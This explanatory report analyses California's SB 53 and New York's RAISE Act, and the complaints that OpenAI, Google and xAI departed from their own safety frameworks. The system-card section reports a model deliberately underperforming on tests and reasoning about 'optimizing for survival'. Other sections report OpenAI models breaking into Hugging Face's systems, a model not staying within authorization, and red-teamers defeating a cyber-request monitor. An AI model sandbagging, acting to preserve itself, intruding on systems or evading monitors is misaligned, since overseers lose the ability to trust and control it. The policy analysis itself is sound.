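# What California SB 53 and the New York RAISE Act tell state governments about frontier AI developers

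## What the two laws require, and which offices receive it

California and New York each have a law on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mostly require documents. The companies must write down how they handle the most serious risks from their models, publish part of what they write, send another part confidentially to a state office, and report certain accidents. Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach or lets the state veto a release. This report is about what an official in Sacramento or Albany would know about one of these companies from the required documents.

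*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a response to a shortage of evidence, which means legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. On this account, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Critics doubt that the law provides for this verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Judging by the text alone, the critics have a point, because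 SB 53 gives no state office a power of its own to inspect a company's records or test a model. Officials therefore have to start from what the company has written and what its employees are willing to tell them.

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 that would have put duties on suppliers of computing power and on auditors as well as on AI developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of such laws. He signed the narrower SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after striking a deal with the legislature to amend it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley). She objected that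 the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the December text and replaced it with a new Article 44-B of the General Business Law, most of it modelled closely on SB 53. Law-firm pages on the December text are still easy to find, but they are out of date on important points. For instance, the firm Alston & Bird described incident reports going to the attorney general and the state's homeland security agency, but under the final text they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

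Illinois has since enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. California may go further. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order that revives parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. In November, his administration recommended state-set safety standards and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The reporting duties of 2025 stand until the legislature acts on those recommendations.

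### Which models and companies the laws cover

The first threshold in both laws is computing power. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to the model, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The wording is the same in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and in the final New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to exceed the threshold, so a company can fall under the law before its model is finished.

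An official could not check a developer's training compute from the paperwork, because neither law lists it among the contents of any document that a company must publish or file. New York's new office could ask for the figure, since the office decides what goes into the registration form. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company or a model is covered.

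The second line is revenue. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's December text had used a test based on computing instead. The March rewrite replaced that test with California's figure. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors, sold $40 million worth of services last year, and trained a model above the computing line would not be one. It must publish a few basic facts when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It does not have to publish a safety framework or tell either state about the risks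 of the models it runs in-house, even if its model is as capable as a large developer's, because the revenue test measures only last year's sales.

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a public-private research consortium. SB 53 has no such geographical limit and no university exemption, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal government body.

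Which document a company must produce depends on what it does with a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The third party does not have to be the general public, so on the plain wording a release to a few paying customers is a deployment. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing is not. Internal use, meaning the developer's own use of its models, including unreleased ones, is not deployment either. Both laws refer to internal use repeatedly, but neither defines it. A company that uses thousands of copies of an unreleased model to write its software has not deployed the model, so it does not have to publish a transparency report.

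The last of the shared definitions does the most work. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do one of these things:

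- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some harms. Ten separate thefts of $200 million each would not meet the threshold, even though they total $2 billion. If a human hacker directs a model step by step through the technical work of a cyberattack, the attack has human oversight and so falls outside the second kind of conduct, however much damage it does. Both laws also exclude risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in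 the value of shares does not count as property damage. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, so the final figure is much stricter on companies.

The safety framework, the risk sections of the transparency report and the internal-use summary all concern catastrophic risk in this sense, so the same limits apply to them. A company could have a serious privacy problem, for example, without having to report it to either state under these laws.

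### What each document contains, and where it goes

| Document | Who owes it | Who receives it | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | No office; the company posts it on its own website | Standing duty, with a review at least once a year; material changes go up within 30 days, with reasons | Yes, apart from redactions |
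| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | No office; the company posts it on its own website | Before or at the moment of deploying a new or substantially modified model | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | California: Cal OES. New York: DIGIT | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California: the developer specifies it. New York: the developer requests it and DIGIT must agree | No |
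| Incident report | All frontier developers | California: Cal OES. New York: DIGIT. Imminent danger: a suitable authority, such as the police | California: 15 days from discovery. New York: 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief. Both: 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | No; the governor and legislature get anonymized yearly information |
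| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers, in New York only | DIGIT | In place by 1 January 2027; renewal every two years, or sooner after a change of ownership or other material change | DIGIT publishes a list of filers, without contact details |

Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. DIGIT is New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

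The safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is the company's account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics. These include the thresholds at which the company judges a capability dangerous, the precautions it then applies, and how it reviews both before it deploys the model or uses it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors, its internal governance, its response to incidents, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The remaining topics are relevant standards, how the framework is updated, and catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

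The two states require frameworks covering the same ten topics. Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks identical, but the instructions differ slightly. California requires a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires one "in detail" of how the company "handles" it. It is unclear whether this difference will lead to longer documents in 2027, since most companies will presumably write one framework for both states.

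Neither law specifies the thresholds or the precautions. But a company commits a violation simply by failing to follow the framework it writes. This gives the framework some force and also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises modest.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must give seven facts, including the release date, the intended uses, the languages and types of output the model supports, and a way for the public to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a larger document such as a system card, the long technical report that AI companies tend to issue with a new model.

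SB 53 directs the company to publish these two documents "clearly and conspicuously" on its own website rather than send them to the state. Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers a portal for only two kinds of submission, critical safety incidents and internal-use summaries. New York's codified section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), also provides for publication on the company's website, although another section allows DIGIT to consider requiring companies to send their frameworks to the state as well.

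A California official who wants to know how a company decides that a model is safe to release reads the same redacted document as a journalist or a competitor. The company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows, and it must keep the full text for five years. Neither law requires it to give the unredacted text to Cal OES or DIGIT. The five-year rule presumably exists so that an investigator can request the text later.

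The internal-use summary gives officials information that the public does not receive. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Both states require this every three months by default but allow another "reasonable schedule". In California, the developer sets that schedule itself and notifies Cal OES in writing, while in New York it must request the schedule and DIGIT must agree. (Section 1422 of the final New York statute contains this alternative, though Morrison Foerster mention only the three-month interval.) The difference could matter when models change every few weeks. If a company proposed to report twice a year, DIGIT could refuse, but Cal OES would have to dispute whether the schedule was reasonable.

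### How the clocks run for an incident

A critical safety incident is one of four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. An incident report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. Members of the public may also submit reports. Both offices must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

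California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York gives it 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose a company's engineers learn such facts on Monday 11 January 2027, and the company formally concludes on Friday 15 January that a critical safety incident took place. New York's deadline is Thursday 14 January if the 72 hours start when the engineers learn the facts, or Monday 18 January if they start at the formal conclusion. The statute has no rule for which starting point applies when they differ. The earlier one seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could postpone its deadline by postponing its decision. California's deadline would be 26 or 30 January, depending on which day the company "discovered" the incident, a word that SB 53 leaves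 undefined.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours. Developers send this warning to whichever authority suits the incident, such as a police force or public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES or DIGIT, so the office that administers the law may learn of the worst emergencies from someone else.

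Both laws also allow for a federal reporting system, though none exists yet. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's, Cal OES and DIGIT may each designate them, and developers may then meet their state duty by following the federal rules. New York would still require a copy of each federal report when the developer files it. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so California officials could stop receiving reports of incidents that New York officials would still see.

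### Who enforces the laws, and the penalties

Three California offices have roles under SB 53. Cal OES receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and its Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts the reporting page. From January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated incident information. It cannot fine anyone, and only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The Attorney General also receives reports from covered employees, the staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, whom SB 53 protects against retaliation. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year but receives no company documents under the law.

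New York gives more of the work to one office, DIGIT, which receives the incident reports, internal-use summaries and registrations. DIGIT also charges the large developers for the cost of running the system and can write rules, including new reporting requirements. Its own yearly reports begin in January 2028. The state's Attorney General brings the lawsuits. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 and had begun hiring. The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, as both CSIS and Morrison Foerster point out, so New York's officials will lack a reporting channel that California included in its statute.

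The violations are the same in both states: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the December text. In both states the amount depends on how serious the violation is. Neither statute explains how to count violations, such as whether ignoring a framework for six months is one violation or many. The count could matter more than the cap, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold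 for the "large" category, takes in $1 million in less than a day.

DIGIT can impose only one penalty without going to court. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day the company operates in New York without a current disclosure statement or leaves false information in the statement uncorrected, plus any assessment the company owes.

The million-dollar penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer, such as a start-up with $40 million in sales, has the same duty to report a critical safety incident on time, but neither attorney general could use these provisions to fine it for failing to do so.

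## Published safety frameworks and release reports: the complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

Safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it later published about a model. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did this twice with OpenAI in 2026. Both times, it concluded that OpenAI had broken SB 53, and OpenAI said it had complied.

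### What a framework must describe

Companies were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The California Legislature acknowledged this practice in SB 53's findings but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. SB 53 therefore requires each large frontier developer to describe ten specified matters.

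OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it now uses for this purpose, on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The table compares the framework's contents with the statute's ten matters.

| Matter in the statute | OpenAI's framework |
| --- | --- |
| Standards and industry best practice | Draws on an international standard (ISO 42001) and a US government one (the NIST risk management framework) |
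| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation |
| Precautions that follow from the assessments | "Appropriate" ones; no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Tests before deployment, and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk |
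| Outside assessors | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Updates to the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report | A yearly assessment of the framework; possible lighter tests when OpenAI updates a model, with no measure of how much change counts |
| Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, multi-factor login, approval by several people, detailed logs |
| Critical safety incidents | An outline of an internal response plan |
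| Internal governance | An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations; a board committee oversees material changes to the framework |
| Risk from internal use | Covers internal deployment "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight |

OpenAI addresses all ten in some form, which may be all that the law demands. Several of the entries commit it to very little.

SB 53 holds each company only to what it has written. A company that promises four weeks of outside testing for every model violates the law if it gives one model three weeks. A competitor that promises outside testing "where useful" probably doesn't violate the law if it never finds such testing useful. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the requirement as adopting a safety plan of your choice, being honest about it and changing it as needed.

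Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* calls the result "disclosure of intentions" because the law doesn't prohibit any deployment or require independent audits or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards). Supporters see this freedom as a merit. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's research, reports the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Companies have so far decided for themselves how detailed their frameworks should be, but Singer and colleagues list the proper level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing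 the law.

Even a detailed framework can leave the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older and fuller policy that OpenAI keeps alongside its SB 53 framework, lets the company's leaders reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI could release a model against the group's advice without violating the policy. It also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so and still protects more than the competitor does. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the policy does not ensure any particular precaution.

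### Changes, redactions and false statements

A company must review its framework every year but has to update it only "as appropriate". Nobody has to approve a material change or find the company's reasons for it convincing.

A company also has 30 days to publish such a change. It could drop a testing requirement on 1 March, release a model on 5 March that would have failed the test, and publish the new framework on 31 March. For almost four weeks, outsiders would be checking the release against a policy the company had already abandoned. SB 53 has no rule on which version binds the company in the meantime.

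The permission to redact trade secrets was one of several late concessions to industry that weakened the bill before Newsom signed it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A company can also leave out a great deal without redacting anything, because a transparency report need only summarize the risk assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the release report for a programming model, describes its account of the cyber safeguards as a public summary of an internal report with further details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication. On a plain reading of SB 53, a company doesn't have to explain omissions of this kind or keep the full text for five years, so the internal report might no longer exist if an investigator asked for it three years later.

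The rule against false or misleading statements also applies outside the required documents, so a spokesperson's remark to a journalist could be a violation. The good-faith exception requires a statement to be both sincere and reasonable. An executive who believes a model is harmless without having looked at the test results would probably not qualify. The exception covers only statements, so it does not protect a company that fails to follow its framework, even if the company honestly misread it.

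### What a release report must contain

The seven facts that every frontier developer must publish also include its website address and any general restrictions on use. All seven would fit on half a page, and none has to concern danger. The law sets no minimum length for the summaries that large developers add. The summary of outside evaluators' involvement might need only one sentence, such as "Two outside firms tested the model."

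OpenAI published far more than this about GPT-5.3-Codex, including unfavorable results that are useful to officials who want to know whether a model's safeguards hold. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking an automated monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They found six techniques that defeated it on every sample request, and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a single message that got through on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, and recorded it reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

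In the same document, OpenAI says that the red-teamers worked with earlier models, not the final GPT-5.3-Codex, and that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one of its hacking tests because of technical problems. Readers know this because OpenAI chose to mention it. SB 53 does not require a company to publish its test data or let anyone repeat a test, so the main protection against a selective or careless account is the rule on misleading statements. Applying that rule would require evidence from inside the company.

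### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by carrying out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but could not rule it out. In the company's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

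The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that a High rating required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from working against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

The disagreement is about one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI listed protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" with no other condition. In the neighboring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to bypass monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack,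 without human direction.

OpenAI had already addressed the issue in the system card when the complaint appeared. The company wrote that it had recently noticed the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in a future version. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

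The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. The column listing safeguards for a High cyber rating states the requirement without the condition, so a reader has to take the condition from another column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, gave the same reading of the row long before the dispute, though it added "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

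OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, since a safeguard presumably exists to deal with the risk described next to it, and that risk is smaller if the model cannot work alone for long. But the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which the company shows that its precautions are sufficient. OpenAI could have prepared one for its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex and argued the point there. Instead, it conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, because the monitoring was not immediate and so could not prevent harm.

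The published documents are much less helpful on the facts. The duty depends on large-scale internal deployment, but OpenAI did not publish how many employees used the model or what they used it for. It did write that a "large-scale monitoring system" covered all internal use of its Codex tools with standard software, which suggests heavy use.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, while the security firm Irregular found that it could not solve any of the challenges in a test of multi-stage cyber operations. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. An outsider cannot tell from this evidence whether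 the model was capable of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI may not have been able to tell either.

The Preparedness Framework's legal status is also uncertain. Nolan described its commitments as legally binding, and in her account OpenAI disputed what they meant but not that they were binding. But the framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. In May, OpenAI designated the newer Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and that document has no counterpart to the disputed line. By July, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) was calling the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. Johnston told her that the models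 in the intrusion clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

OpenAI may therefore have made the promise harder for California to enforce without withdrawing it. If the company breaks a commitment that appears only in the older policy, the state would probably have to argue that the commitment was a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. That would be harder to prove than a failure to follow the framework, because the good-faith exception would apply.

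The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

### The GPT-6 Astra complaint, September 2026

A dispute over the newer framework began within four months. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of at least three violations. They concerned a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any of these releases in any of the framework's four categories, and the system cards had no sections that matched the categories. The Midas Project stressed the omission of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

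OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. It had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. It did not tell Forlini why it had published no tiers.

Part of the complaint looks weaker because OpenAI commits to less in its framework than Forlini describes. Forlini describes a promise to give each new model a tier from one to three in all four categories. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to publish in that category, and it does not expressly promise to publish tier numbers.

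For cyber offense, only the tier's label may be missing. OpenAI defines Tier 3 in almost the same words as the "Critical" level of its older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, states that Astra is the company's first model to reach that level. Readers with both frameworks can therefore infer that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons also corresponds to the Preparedness Framework's "High" level.

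Loss of control is different because the older policy has no such category. In the newer framework, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that models undergo tests before deployment to see whether they have reached a new tier. If OpenAI did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to summarize the assessment and its results in the transparency report. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework.

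OpenAI's best remaining argument is that it carried out the assessment under other names. The older policy covers AI self-improvement, which the newer one counts as a source of loss of control, and OpenAI calls its other loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". This might satisfy a court, but the public would still lack a clear account of a risk that OpenAI itself had been warning about. On this point the second complaint seems stronger than the first, because The Midas Project looked for a summary and did not find one, which it could do without knowing how OpenAI uses its models or how autonomous they are.

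An outsider still cannot tell whether OpenAI skipped the assessment or did it without reporting it. OpenAI's internal records would show which, and California's lawsuit against the company could uncover such records. Either way, the possible penalty is small relative to OpenAI's valuation, which Gallagher puts at $730 billion. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million.

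In August, a month before the complaint, OpenAI was rewriting the older policy because Astra was close to the Critical cyber level, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Under the 2025 text, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore had to decide what counted as adequate for a model it already had and wanted to release.

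### How specific other companies' thresholds are

A numerical threshold makes it much easier to notice when a company departs from its framework. Gallagher gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which wrote in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company explained that the threshold did not apply to a model for programming. California could not have penalized xAI because SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but under the present law anyone could have spotted the discrepancy quickly. A company can still aim for a score just under the threshold, and a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

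Google's framework similarly promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found the mode safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report.

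Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which is plausible but unproven. Under SB 53, a company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a substantially modified model, and its own framework is supposed to explain what counts as substantial. Google's wording is so loose that an official would struggle to show that a report was late.

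Anthropic, like OpenAI, has two documents. The more detailed one is its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework is much thinner and has risk tiers but no binding precautions attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher writes from the complainant's side, but *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, also criticizes the revision. The index still credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to outside audits. This praise is presumably for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and which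 California cannot enforce as a framework.

The same index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's two frameworks also differ on internal use. The Preparedness Framework applies to significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) even if OpenAI deploys them only internally, provided they are a substantial advance in capability. The framework for SB 53 covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and OpenAI does not say which. Anthropic covers its internal use in separate public risk reports.

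Two weeks after the Astra complaint, OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer Astra model, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". This sounds like a finding about loss of control, which the Midas Project had been asking to have assessed. Because OpenAI did not release the model, it did not have to publish a transparency report on the tests or say publicly whether its own staff would keep using the model.

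## Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and Anthropic's public risk reports

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, which it called only "Model 2", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Employees were using both models "heavily" for coding and other work, and Anthropic said it trains many exploratory models like Model 2 that it doesn't intend to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that the company never deploys. The company could use such a model internally for months, including to help build its successor, and then retire it without SB 53 requiring it to publish anything about that model in particular.

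*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives several reasons to worry about internal use. AI developers are likely to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. Their internal models will usually be stronger than their public ones and may have fewer safeguards, especially during tests of dangerous capabilities. (One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July was unreleased.) The gap between internal and public models could also widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Claude already writes a "large majority" of Anthropic's production code.

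The main regular document about such models that reaches a state office is the internal-use summary.

### What California's clause requires

SB 53 states this duty in one sentence, which Cal OES reproduces on its reporting page. Companies must summarize "any assessment" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but nearly every part of the sentence leaves them some choice.

On a natural reading, "any assessment" is probably broad enough to include an informal memo by the safety team as well as a formal study. But SB 53 doesn't define "assessment", and the clause does not itself require a company to make one. A company that made none in a given quarter would apparently have nothing to send, and the clause does not require it to file a statement saying so.

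SB 53 also does not specify what the summary must contain. An incident report must cover four points and a release report must give seven facts, but a summary need not include the model's name, the date when staff began to use it, the number of copies running, the work those copies do or the tests behind the conclusion. Two paragraphs ending in "we judge the risk to be low" might be enough, though a conscientious company could send fifty pages.

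The law allows companies to redact trade secrets only from documents they publish, so this permission doesn't cover redactions in a confidential summary. However, a company that chooses what to summarize can still leave the sensitive parts out.

Even the default three-month interval leaves long gaps. If a company sends a summary on 2 January and gives most of its staff a new model on 5 January, the state might not hear about the new model's risks until early April. The clause mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but it is unclear whether these would update the risk assessment or only the schedule, and the company would presumably judge what is appropriate.

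SB 53 requires Cal OES to provide a confidential way to submit the summaries and to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, though somebody presumably reads them.

Cal OES does not state on its reporting page how many summaries it has received. Its yearly report, required from January 2027, only has to cover critical safety incidents, so the legislature may not learn the number from that either.

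### Whether a company can report less by assessing less

Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires a company to report only the assessments it makes, and sets no minimum standard for them, the company gains by skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. California's clause, read alone, fits that description.

Besides the clause on summaries, the law requires a large developer to have a framework that covers internal use and to follow it. So a company that promised in its framework to write an assessment before each extensive internal use, then skipped one, would violate the law even though it had nothing to summarize.

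But the reply doesn't work if the framework is vague. OpenAI's framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", so if OpenAI didn't assess internal deployment in a given quarter, California would have trouble showing that the framework required it to.

The reply is even weaker on the quality of assessments. A company can spend six weeks testing whether its model can evade monitoring, or just send a questionnaire to a few employees, and in either case it has made an assessment and can report that the risk is low.

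Anthropic's public risk report of February 2026 shows that a developer's assessment can rest on weak evidence. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the framing was flawed and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

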